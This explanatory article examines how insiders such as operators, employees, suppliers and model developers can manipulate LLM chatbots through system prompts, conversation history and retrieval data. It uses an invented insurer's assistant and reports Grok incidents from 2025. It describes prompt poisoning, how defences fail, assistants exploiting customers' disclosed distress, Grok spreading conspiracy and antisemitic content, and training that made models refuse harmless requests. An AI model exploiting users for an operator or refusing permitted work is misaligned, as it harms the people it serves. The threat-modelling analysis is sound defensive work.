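# Insider manipulation of system prompts and retrieval data in LLM chatbots

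## How a chatbot's answer is assembled and who controls each part

A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) writes each reply as a continuation of all the text the model has been given. The user supplies only some of that text. The rest comes from the organisation that runs the chatbot, the company that trained the model, and documents that software looks up while the user waits. In insider manipulation, someone with legitimate authority over this unseen text uses that authority to turn the chatbot against its users or the organisation that runs it. The insider does not need to break in. Adding a sentence to a settings page or changing a paragraph in a help article may be enough, and the user sees neither change.

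How far such a change reaches, and who could notice it, depends on where in the system the text sits.

### An insurer's assistant

Calder Mutual is an invented health insurer with an assistant on its website. A member with a painful knee asks the assistant whether her plan covers an MRI and whether she needs approval first.

The model developer is the company that trained the language model. Calder rents the model through an API, a connection over which Calder's software sends text and gets text back. Calder is the operator, the organisation that deploys the model as a chatbot and writes its instructions. The member is the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction in *Claude's Constitution* between itself, the operators who build on its API and the end users.

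"Operator" covers people with different powers. At Calder, a product manager edits the assistant's instructions, an administrator decides which documents the search covers, and a claims employee writes help articles. A hospital network is a document contributor because it sends in its clinic directory and patient leaflets. A supplier sells Calder the chat software that connects these pieces.

### Model weights and the system prompt

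The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned, including how it treats instructions from different sources. When the model developer hosts the model, as here, only the developer can inspect or alter them. Calder would hold the weights itself if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Calder can learn of a new version from announcements such as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The member may not know which model Calder uses.

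The next part is the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever configures the chatbot places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Calder's system prompt tells the model to answer questions about cover, cite the document it relies on and leave medical advice to doctors. *AISPA*, an audit of commercial system prompts (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes such prompts as the main way companies turn a general-purpose model into a specific product.

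The system prompt often has more than one layer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, uses "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds and "developer" for messages from the company building the application (the operator). OpenAI may insert its own messages into Calder's requests, and the document acknowledges that API customers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a supply chain in which most parties see only their own additions. In some chains, nobody may be well placed to know all the instructions behind a reply.

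A system prompt need not carry that name, either. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, call it explicit when it sits in a separate, labelled field of the API request, and implicit when it steers the model from somewhere else. They list three implicit forms:

- an instruction that the software joins to the user's own text in a single string;
- an opening instruction in a conversation that goes on governing the later turns;
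- a default prompt that comes with the model even when the operator writes none.

The first form matters most for anyone reviewing Calder's assistant. If the chat software adds a line about tone to every member's question, that line works as a system prompt, but a reviewer who reads only the field labelled "system prompt" will miss it.

The product manager can write Calder's system prompt, and in practice the supplier can too, because its code carries the prompt to the model. Guo and Cai describe third-party libraries as one way for an attacker to reach the prompt, either through a flaw in a legitimate library or through a backdoor in one built for the attack. A supplier acting in bad faith would already have that access.

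Edits to a system prompt take effect quickly. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that several parties can change the prompt at any moment by editing its text, without retraining the model, and that users do not see the edit or recognize its effects as the result of one. Their example is Anthropic, whose system prompts for Claude went within months from permitting some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to prohibiting graphic treatments of them. Outsiders could follow that change because Anthropic publishes these prompts. Calder does not publish its prompts, so only people with access to its version history, if it keeps one, could see a comparable change.

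Asking the assistant about its system prompt is no substitute for reading the prompt. Microsoft suggests a system prompt to customers of its Azure OpenAI service that tells the model to decline questions about its rules because they are confidential. Neumann and colleagues conclude from practices like this that a model's statements about its own prompt are unreliable.

### Conversation history

Suppose the member has already exchanged a few messages with the assistant. Guo and Cai point out that most LLM APIs keep no memory between requests, so the operator's software has to manage the history. Calder's software therefore resends the earlier conversation with each new question.

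This lets the software change the conversation history that the model receives. OpenAI lets API customers send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. An administrator or supplier could insert an earlier reply telling the member that her plan excludes scans, and the model would have no separate record to check it against. The chat window on her screen could still show the true exchange. Only someone who compared that window with the request Calder sent would find the difference.

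Omission can happen without any ill intent. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI's software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts still reach the model. At Calder, a member who mentioned an add-on to her plan forty messages ago could get an answer that doesn't take it into account. Products may also carry material from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions among the features, beyond the model itself, that shape what users experience.

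### Retrieved passages

The model's training will not have covered the current terms of Calder's plans. Calder therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The passages come from a collection called the retrieval corpus, which at Calder holds plan booklets, help articles and the hospital network's leaflets.

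Before any member writes, software indexes the corpus so that it can search the documents by meaning. When a question arrives, the software searches the index and inserts the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model then generates an answer from that input.

Commercial products add their own steps. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a semantic search that can find similar material even when few or no keywords match. OpenAI says its file search tool rewrites the user's query, breaks a complex one into several searches, runs both keyword and semantic searches, and reranks the results before the model answers. The tool might turn the member's question into one search for "MRI knee cover" and another for "approval before imaging", neither of which she sees.

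Employees and document contributors can write to the corpus, each in their own documents, without any access to the system prompt. Administrators control something less obvious, the retrieval settings. OpenAI's *File search* guide lets customers limit the number of results and filter them by attributes attached to each file. A filter can keep the approval guide out of every answer while the guide itself stays exactly as it was, so a check of the document's edit history would turn up nothing. (How the ranking of passages works, and how someone could exploit it, is a longer matter.)

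Citations show the user a little of this part. OpenAI's tool cites files in its replies, but it returns the search results only if the customer's software requests them. By default, then, even Calder may keep no copy of the passages behind a given answer. If a citation links to an open document, the member can read what the assistant cited, but not what the search left out.

### The member's message and the order of authority

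The user's own message is the only input that she writes. Text that she never typed can also reach the model labeled as "user" input, because OpenAI defines the "user" role as input from end users or a catch-all for other data that the application wants to give the model.

The context, now complete, is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply: the system prompt, conversation history, retrieved passages and new message, in one sequence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis of failures at this point, that LLMs have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for ranking conflicting instructions.

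Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker places instructions in the model's input that subvert the system designer's intent. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions, and indirect when an outsider hides them in content that the chatbot later reads. It would be indirect if, for example, a clinic planted an instruction in its web page for language models to recommend that clinic, and Calder's assistant read the page.

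Developers have responded with the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank the system prompt above user messages, and both above retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed it at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy* and used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflicted, it learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but the training also led the model to refuse some harmless requests.

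OpenAI has since set out a longer order of authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, the operator's messages, the user's messages and easily overridden guidelines. Quoted text and the output of tools (programs the model can call, such as a search) have no authority by default. The company's release notes for a later revision of the document, on August 18, 2026, list no changes to this order.

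Models follow such orders imperfectly. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests conflicts between the system prompt and the user separately from conflicts between the user and text that a tool returns. It finds that models that follow the system prompt over the user may still follow the tool's text over the user. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that the benchmark covers 37 model variants. It also cites work by Leong in which a model could identify a forged claim of authority and, in some configurations, still make the conflicting tool call.

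Even a model that obeyed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would not rule out insider manipulation. Wallace and colleagues considered users who attack an application and third parties who attack a user, but not operators who attack their own users. The hierarchy also gives the operator's text more weight than the users' text. The root rules do bind the operator, but OpenAI keeps them few, and most are prohibitions.

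The hierarchy also does not deal with false information. Under it, the model should disregard *instructions* inside a retrieved passage and treat them as information. A help article wrongly stating that Calder's basic plan excludes MRI scans contains no instruction, and the model has been given no reason to distrust it. OpenAI also advises developers to mark off untrusted text, because it can otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to tell malicious instructions from the developer's own. If Calder's software pasted passages unmarked into the system prompt, the model should still, under the specification, make a best effort to work out where they begin and end and treat them as quoted text without authority. That effort could fail, and a planted instruction could then pass for one of Calder's.

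### Reply and logs

The model writes its answer, sometimes after reasoning that OpenAI hides from both operator and user, except perhaps in summary. The answer then goes to Calder's software, which can filter, shorten or rewrite it before displaying it. OpenAI states that in API applications the model cannot determine how its output relates to what the end user sees, or even whether there is an end user separate from the operator.

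Finally, the exchange may go into logs. Calder's software handles every message, so Calder can store them all, including anything the member has disclosed about her knee. The model developer may also look at the exchange. OpenAI reports that it automatically monitors for violations of its usage policies, and that a human reviews a case before it is referred to the police. A log of the complete context would give an investigator the best evidence of manipulation, since a log of only questions and replies would show little more than the member saw.

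The table below shows what each party can do to each part of the system for Calder, assuming a hosted model. The entries are an interpretation of how such systems work, not measurements. W means that a party can write or alter the part, R means that the party can read it, and C means that the party can see that someone changed it. Brackets mark powers that depend on contracts, settings or job role. The user can inspect only her own messages, the displayed reply and its citations, and she cannot tell whether the reply or citations have been changed.

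| Part | Model developer | Operator's administrators | Other employees | Document contributor | Software supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | W R C | (C) | – | – | – | – |
| Model developer's system messages | W R C | – | – | – | – | – |
| Operator's system prompt | (R) | W R C | (R) | – | (W R C) | – |
| History as sent to the model | (R) | W R C | (R) | – | (W R C) | W, own messages |
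| Retrieval corpus | (R) | W R C | W R, own articles | W R, own documents | (W R C) | – |
| Retrieval settings | (W R C) | W R C | – | – | (W R C) | – |
| Retrieved passages | (R) | (R) | – | – | (W R) | – |
| User's new message | (R) | (W) R | (R) | – | (W R) | W R |
| Reply and citations as displayed | – | (W) R C | (R) | – | (W R C) | R |
| Operator's logs | – | W R C | (R) | – | (W R C) | – |

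## Writing a threat model that includes insiders

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they could do, and which parts of the system the defenders assume are sound. Guo and Cai found that earlier research on LLMs dealt mainly with attacks through the user's messages and the model's output. A threat model that includes insiders starts with people who can already edit the prompt, the documents or the settings. It has to state when an edit they are allowed to make becomes an attack.

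For Calder's assistant, the writer can fill in five entries for each case:

1. The victim, who may be the members, Calder or both.
2. The insider, named by role ("whoever approves changes to the prompt") so that the entry survives a change of staff.
3. What the insider may legitimately change, and for what purpose.
4. The aim, stated as an effect on the answers or on what members disclose.
5. Who could notice, and which record they would have to read.

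A threat model starts with the victim because the same edit can harm one party and benefit another. If Calder's managers asked for a line that recommends its most expensive plan to everyone, that line may well be an attack on the members, though it is not an attack on Calder.

To find out the purpose in the third entry, the writer has to ask whoever granted the access, because the permission system will show what an employee can open but probably not why he has access. For example, a claims employee's login may let him edit any article about claims, but Calder gave it to him to keep the articles accurate.

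Suppose Calder's managers want fewer members to appeal refused claims, so they have the product manager add a line to the system prompt that discourages appeals. The insiders are the managers, acting through the product manager, and the victims are members whose claims were refused. The managers are allowed to change any part of the system prompt, and could legitimately use it to direct appeals to a particular form. The product manager and the chat supplier could notice the added line by reading the prompt, as could the model developer if its contract allows. A member would see a polite answer that leaves out the deadline for appealing.

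The writer should also record the threat model's assumptions. Guo and Cai assume that the language model itself has not been tampered with. That is reasonable when the suspect is a Calder employee, but not when the suspect is the company that trained the language model.

### Four kinds of insider

An operator may itself want the chatbot to give answers that harm users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant. A customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no goal in its system prompt, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. Internal review offers little protection against this because the reviewers work for the people who ordered the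 change. An outside auditor might catch it, or an employee might report it.

An employee acting against the operator uses their part of the operator's authority for something the operator never approved. A Calder administrator with a stake in an imaging clinic could make the assistant favour that clinic, and one with a grievance could make it promise cover that Calder doesn't sell. Members may suffer in both cases, but here Calder has a reason to investigate and owns the records it would need. Requiring a second person to approve each edit could stop this employee, but it wouldn't stop managers who agree with one another.

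A contributor can write only to its own documents. The hospital network's leaflet might describe all its clinics as approved for MRI scans when Calder has approved only some of them, and the network might regard the claim as marketing. Under the instruction hierarchy, instructions in the network's documents carry no authority, but the model may still repeat the claims in them. Calder can check the leaflet against its own contracts, but someone has to remember to do it.

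A supplier or model developer is upstream of the operator and can change things that the operator cannot see. The chat supplier could add a line to the prompt after Calder's staff had approved it. The developer could alter the weights or its own system messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes third-party models whose makers built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It cites research in which such backdoors persisted after the customer trained the model further. When the supplier or developer is the attacker, Calder is a victim along with its members.

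Someone who breaks into a supplier is a different adversary. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, describes attackers who reach a business through compromised plugins that its developers use. In that case the supplier is also a victim, though Calder may be just as exposed.

### Stolen passwords and third-party apps

Someone who logs in with an administrator's stolen password has an insider's access but not an insider's authority, so the definition used here makes them an external attacker. The case still belongs in two places in the threat model, because Calder needs the usual account protections to prevent it and the same controls that would catch a dishonest administrator to detect it. Once the edit is in the prompt, it looks identical to one made by a dishonest administrator. The edit log will also show it under the name of the administrator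 whose password was stolen.

Employees who exceed their own permissions raise a similar problem. A claims employee who borrows a colleague's login to change the system prompt is an insider for help articles but an outsider for the prompt. It is easiest to decide who counts as an insider separately for each part of the system.

App builders are harder to classify. Guo and Cai include an attacker who builds an application with a poisoned prompt and distributes it through an app store. They class this as a phishing or trojanised app, meaning one that hides a harmful function behind a useful one, but the builder wrote the prompt and has full authority over it. A builder who also runs the app is an operator acting against its users, whether the business is a criminal front or an ordinary company with an undisclosed sales target. A builder whom Calder hires to make its assistant is a supplier.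 When the app is distributed through a store, the store could also notice the poisoned prompt, and Jiang and colleagues name a platform that hosts many operators' assistants as a possible auditor.

### Two published threat models

Guo and Cai describe their attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and means of access. The attacker wants the chatbot to produce malicious output consistently, which may be less accurate or actively harmful. The attacker knows what kind of LLM system the target is, but may not know which company's model it uses or what users type. The attacker can rewrite any part of the system prompt and send a few prepared user messages at the start, but cannot control what real users send later.

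The attacker is an outsider who can gain access through third-party libraries, exploit a known flaw in the application, or intercept traffic between the application and the model. The attacker can also distribute an app, or share a service in an LLM community, that already contains the poisoned prompt.

An insider at Calder would have most of these powers on the first day of work, and would know more than an intruder. The product manager knows which model Calder rents. An administrator can read the logs to see how members phrase their questions, and can edit the conversation history directly instead of preparing it with early messages. Guo and Cai's assumptions therefore fit an intruder but understate what an insider can do.

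Jiang and colleagues' threat model includes a developer, an operator, a customer, and an auditor who sees the conversation but not the system prompt. They treat the operator as the system's owner, so nobody has to break in. The software works as its owner wishes and harms the customer through advice that reads well.

In this setting, they study one type of manipulation, in which the assistant uses a weakness the customer has disclosed, such as distress or lack of money, to push the operator's goal. Arguing from an option's merits, expressing sympathy and explaining costs don't count. They also model the operator as a single party with a single will, so their model doesn't cover an administrator who works against Calder or a hospital network that contributes a misleading leaflet. Guo and Cai's model doesn't cover those two cases either, because its attacker has no authority at all.

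### When an edit counts as poisoning

Guo and Cai offer what they call the first formalization of system prompt poisoning. Let sᵗ be the original, benign system prompt and sᵖ the altered one. Let X be a set of user messages with at least one member, and let f(s, x) be the output that the model generates from system prompt s and message x. An attack is system prompt poisoning if and only if:

there exist sᵖ and X such that, for every x in X, f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x).

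The condition requires only that the outputs differ. Suppose Calder's product manager corrects an outdated phone number in the system prompt, and X contains one question, which asks what number to call about a claim. The old prompt leads to the old number and the new prompt to the right one, so the correction counts as poisoning. A request for a friendlier tone would change the reply to almost every message. Guo and Cai add that a larger X implies a more general and impactful attack, so the friendlier tone would rank as a far more serious attack than the corrected phone number.

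LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce two different replies to the same question. If f stands for a single reply, an unaltered prompt can therefore satisfy the condition. Comparing the range of replies under each prompt would fix this. The inequality is also symmetric, so deleting a malicious line changes the outputs exactly as much as adding it did. Only the word "benign" distinguishes the two edits, and Guo and Cai give no test for whether a prompt is benign. They also allow for a malicious prompt written from scratch, in which case there may be no earlier prompt to compare it with.

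Their written definition is narrower than their formula. It covers only malicious instructions or information that degrade results or lead to harmful output, which excludes the phone number. A usable definition has to include harm in the formula's condition, and that requires a reference to judge the replies against.

One way to define a harmful change is to compare the assistant's whole configuration (prompt, corpus and settings), c, with a baseline configuration, c₀. Let V(x, y) score how well reply y to message x serves the chosen reference. The change from c₀ to c is harmful if V, averaged over the messages that victims realistically send, falls by more than chance would explain.

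The reference depends on the victim. If an operator may be acting against its users, the reference is the users' interest. If an employee, contributor or supplier may be acting against the operator, the reference is the operator's authorised purpose. The corrected phone number doesn't lower the score under either reference. The airline's voucher line serves the airline's purpose but harms the customer, so it is acceptable under one reference and not the other. Whoever writes the threat model therefore has to specify which reference applies.

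The choice of messages to average over also matters. If 2% of members ask about refused claims, a line that misleads only them will barely change an average over all members, so the average must be taken over messages from the people named as victims.

Jiang and colleagues show how to measure a baseline when no clean earlier prompt exists. They ask a model 20 times to choose between two options, without giving it an operator goal. They keep the scenario if at least 12 answers clearly pick an option and at least 80% of those pick the same one. That option is the "anchor", and the operator's goal becomes the other option. They can then attribute a rise in recommendations of the other option to the goal.

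The anchor records the model's preference, which may not be good for the customer. Without instructions, a model might recommend Calder's more expensive plan to a member with a bad knee, while Calder knows that the cheaper plan covers the same scan. An instruction to promote the cheaper plan would go against the anchor but help her. To exclude some such cases, Jiang and colleagues also require that the reply use the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. Their definition therefore does not cover an operator who misleads customers without mentioning their situation, for example by leaving out the refund.

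The operator needs a written record of the assistant's authorised purpose before any dispute arises. The system prompt can't serve as that record, because an insider may have altered it. A short approved statement would be enough if it is kept where the prompt's editors can't change it.

A claims employee who accidentally types the wrong figure into a help article lowers both scores, so the scores can't be used to establish intent. Edit histories, messages and financial interests may show whether the change was deliberate, but members need the correction either way.

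### How insiders differ from external attackers

The table compares four positions from which someone could manipulate Calder's assistant. Its entries are judgements about a typical hosted system and could differ for a particular contract or product.

| | External attacker | Document contributor | Operator, or employee with prompt access | Supplier or model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | User messages, public pages or a break-in | Its own documents | System prompt, history and settings, often the corpus | Connecting software, or weights and the developer's system messages |
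| Rank of text | User level or lower, unless a break-in succeeds | No authority to instruct, though the model uses its facts | Above the user | Operator's level for a supplier, higher for the developer |
| Knowledge | Mostly inferred from replies | Its own documents and the replies they produce | The prompt, and the logs if the role allows | The software or model in detail, Calder's business less so |
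| Persistence | One conversation, or as long as a page stays in reach | Until someone corrects the document | Until someone corrects the prompt | Until the supplier or developer reverses it |
| Share of users reached | Usually small | Those whose questions match the document | Up to all | Up to all, possibly at many operators |
| Visibility | Logs or a public page may show the text | Calder can read the document, and a citation may lead users to it | Users see only the reply; staff may see the edit | Possibly none for Calder |
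| Attribution | Often hard | Calder knows who owns the document | The edit log names an account, if there is a log | Calder needs the supplier's or developer's records |

Suppose Calder's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. If an outsider plants a web page that the assistant retrieves in 0.5% of them, the page reaches 50 conversations a day. If a contributor changes an article that the assistant retrieves in 8%, the change reaches 800. A line that an administrator adds to the system prompt is present in all 10,000.

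| Change | Conversations a day | Conversations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 50 | 1,500 |
| Corpus edit | 800 | 24,000 |
| System prompt line | 10,000 | 300,000 |

At these rates, the planted page would need 200 days to enter as many conversations as the system prompt line enters in one day. An insider whose edit lasts only a weekend can therefore reach more people than an outsider whose page stays up for a year.

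However, text that reaches more conversations doesn't necessarily do more harm. A line in the prompt about appeals is present in all 10,000 conversations but matters only when a member asks about a refused claim. If 2% do, and the model follows the line every time, it alters 200 answers a day. If the contributor's false figure changes the answer in half of the conversations that retrieve it, it alters 400. The number of altered answers can be estimated as the number of conversations, multiplied by the share that contain the text and by the share of those in which it changes the answer. That last share has to be measured by testing.

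A manipulation that reaches more conversations is also more likely to turn up in a sample. If a reviewer reads the full context of 100 random conversations a day, the daily chance of seeing the planted page is about 40%, compared with more than 99.9% for the corpus edit and 100% for the system prompt line. A reviewer who sees only questions and replies has a harder time detecting the manipulation. Most conversations are unaffected by the corpus edit and can be used for comparison, but the system prompt line is in every conversation, so the altered answers may look like the assistant's normal manner.

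### Defences that trust the system prompt

Several standard defences that protect the system prompt from outsiders either fail against an insider who is authorised to write it or help that insider carry out the attack.

The instruction hierarchy is the clearest case, because a model trained to follow it better also follows an insider's line in the system prompt more reliably. Vassilev and colleagues list related measures, such as wrapping the user's input in tags and adding instructions that tell the model to treat it carefully. The product manager can delete those instructions. Even if they stay, they apply only to the member's text, so the contents of the system prompt go unchecked.

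Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, study agents, which are LLM systems that act through tools. They conclude that safety rules written into prompts meet none of three long-standing requirements for a security mechanism: that nobody can bypass it, that nobody can tamper with it, and that someone can verify it. An insider with permission to edit the prompt can tamper with its rules without any technical skill.

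Filters can also miss insider manipulation. A filter that scans user messages for injected instructions doesn't check the system prompt. One that scans replies for harmful content may pass advice to take a voucher because it reads like ordinary customer service. The operator can also usually turn its filters off.

Defences against prompt theft can work against users. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that detect leaks by comparing the model's reply with the system prompt. Companies have fair reasons to want this, since a good prompt may be a trade secret. But the same check would block a reply that told users about a hidden goal in the prompt that affects them.

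These defences still help somewhat against a contributor who plants instructions, but not against one who plants false facts. To guard against an employee with access to the prompt, Calder needs controls outside it, such as a second approver and a log that the editor can't alter. An operator acting against its users also owns those controls, so users can't rely on them for protection.

### Insiders in the NIST, OWASP and MITRE taxonomies

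Security teams often build threat models from published lists of attacks, so gaps in the lists tend to carry over. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on generative AI lists four capabilities that an attacker may have: control of training data, access to submit queries, control of resources that the model reads at runtime, and control of the model. Resource control fits a document contributor, and model control fits a dishonest developer. The list omits the ability to write the system prompt, which the taxonomy counts among the "higher-trust instructions" that direct prompt injection works against. A map of how developers build and deploy a model includes insider threats in a list of topics it does not show.

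The taxonomy's definitions of harm also favour the system's owner. In an integrity violation, an attacker makes the system perform badly "against its intended objectives". That covers an administrator who sabotages Calder's assistant, but not the airline's assistant, because the airline intends it to sell vouchers. A privacy compromise involves unauthorized access to information, and an operator is normally authorized to read its own logs. Misuse means getting around restrictions imposed by the system's owner. An operator could commit misuse by evading the model developer's restrictions, but not by exploiting its own customers while complying with them.

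OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, released the third version of its Top 10 for LLM applications on August 4, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection ranked first for the third time running. None of the ten category names, listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, refers to insiders. Calder could file a dishonest supplier under "supply chain risks" and a contributor's false article under "misinformation" or "data and model poisoning". An operator's hidden goal has no obvious place. The closest name is "hidden context exposure", but that suggests a concern with hidden text leaking, and the member's problem is that the text stays hidden.

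MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, comes closest in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to the system prompt and tampering with knowledge sources. MITRE adds that such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. *RAG Poisoning* covers false information and malicious instructions placed where a retrieval system will index them. ATLAS has separate entries for two related routes: an agent's memory or the earlier messages in a conversation (*AI Agent Context Poisoning*), and content placed on the victim's system for a tool to retrieve (*AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*).

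These definitions describe the act but don't specify whether the adversary had authority to perform it, so an administrator's edit and an intruder's edit get the same label. A shared label is useful for detection, because the altered prompt is the same in both cases, but which controls will work depends on the adversary's authority. Calder could label the act with the MITRE entry and also record the victim, the adversary's authority and the purpose of the act. If an operator such as Calder acts against its own users, an auditor or regulator would have to write the entry, because the operator can't be expected to record itself as the adversary.

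## Investigating known cases of insider manipulation

Several of the best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers posts on Elon Musk's social network X. Musk's company xAI both develops the model and operates the chatbot, so no other company would normally see the system prompt and be able to contradict xAI about it.

An investigator would ask what text changed, who had authority to change it, how the change was discovered, what the company said, what outsiders confirmed and what the company fixed. Even within a single case, the evidence is stronger for some points than for others. Who made the change is usually the least certain, as the table shows.

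| Case | Evidence for the text | Evidence for who changed it | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Users' screenshots, which xAI confirmed | xAI's word | Mostly users' reports |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI gave the purpose, not the wording | xAI's word | Public replies, which several news outlets checked |
| Grok, July 2025 | Some lines public at the time, others quoted by xAI later | xAI's word | Public replies and newspaper tests |
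| AlienChat, 2023–24 | Court findings | Court findings, which the defence accepts in part | A police sample of chats, though the cause is in dispute |

### Grok and the ignored sources, February 2025

An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's internal instructions in February 2025. VentureBeat reported that they included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. According to Latin Times, Walls said the instruction appeared in the part of the prompt that returns search results. The instruction changed which sources could influence an answer without altering the sources.

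A model's account of its own prompt is unreliable, but in this case xAI confirmed the line. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

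If Babuschkin's account is right, an employee acted against the operator. But outsiders could check only the text of the prompt, which would have been the same whether the employee hoped to please Musk or followed an order. Babuschkin did admit that a single employee could change the live prompt of a public chatbot without anyone else's approval, which doesn't flatter xAI.

Babuschkin also said the system had worked as it should, since xAI lets users see its prompts. The Decoder (2025) contrasted this with an instruction in Grok's prompt not to display it. Babuschkin described that instruction as a precaution against the prompt appearing in replies by accident.

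It is less clear whether the reversal restored Grok's earlier answers. On February 24 Nolan published a reply in which Grok said plainly that Musk amplifies disinformation. By April, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests no longer produced that criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI trained the model further or adjusted its output probabilities. A routine model update or different search results could also explain the difference. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for more transparency about such controls.

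### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users objected, Grok produced an apology and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler of the *New York Times* documented the behaviour first, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. The Decoder reported that X appeared to have deleted the replies afterwards. Musk controls both X and xAI, Grok's developer, so much of the public evidence was on a site with the same owner as the chatbot.

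xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the prompt. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but the statement did not reproduce the wording. The versions in circulation came from Grok. In several replies it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real, and one screenshot showed what Grok presented as its temporary system prompt. These versions fit what users saw, but xAI's statement did not confirm them.

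A day later Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly also called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives". As of May 19, xAI had not said whether the two were connected. If they were, an edit about one country's politics also changed answers on a subject its author may not have considered. By May 21 Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both topics.

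xAI disclosed more about whether the edit was authorized than it had in February. It said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Without the edit log, outsiders can't tell whether an employee evaded the review alone or a senior person told the employee to skip it.

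xAI restored the earlier prompt and announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that stores text and code with a history of changes.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

Only the first gives outsiders something to inspect. It faced a test within two months.

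### Grok and "politically incorrect" claims, July 2025

Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, describes one new instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and another not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Nobody at xAI called this change unauthorised. It followed the direction Musk had announced, and anyone could read the new lines.

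On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an update to other code rather than the new lines. According to the statement, the update brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with removing instructions and identified three that mattered. One encouraged Grok to be blunt even if that offended people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

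Two of those three instructions read like ordinary advice on tone, and a reviewer could easily have approved them.

The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. He also noted that xAI updated the GitHub pages by hand, and urged it to automate the updates. The remedy from May therefore covered only the text that xAI had chosen to publish, not all the text that governed Grok's replies. When Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on the published lines at 10:53 a.m. Eastern time on July 8, the unpublished ones had been running for almost nine hours, according to xAI's own timeline.

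The published lines apparently affected Grok's politics. In *New York Times* tests, which The Decoder summarises, Grok changed its answer about political violence after xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction, and now associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. xAI had also introduced a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, so comparing answers from before and after that date isolates the prompt's effect only if they come from the same model. The tests measured political slant, so they can't settle whether the published lines contributed to the antisemitic replies.

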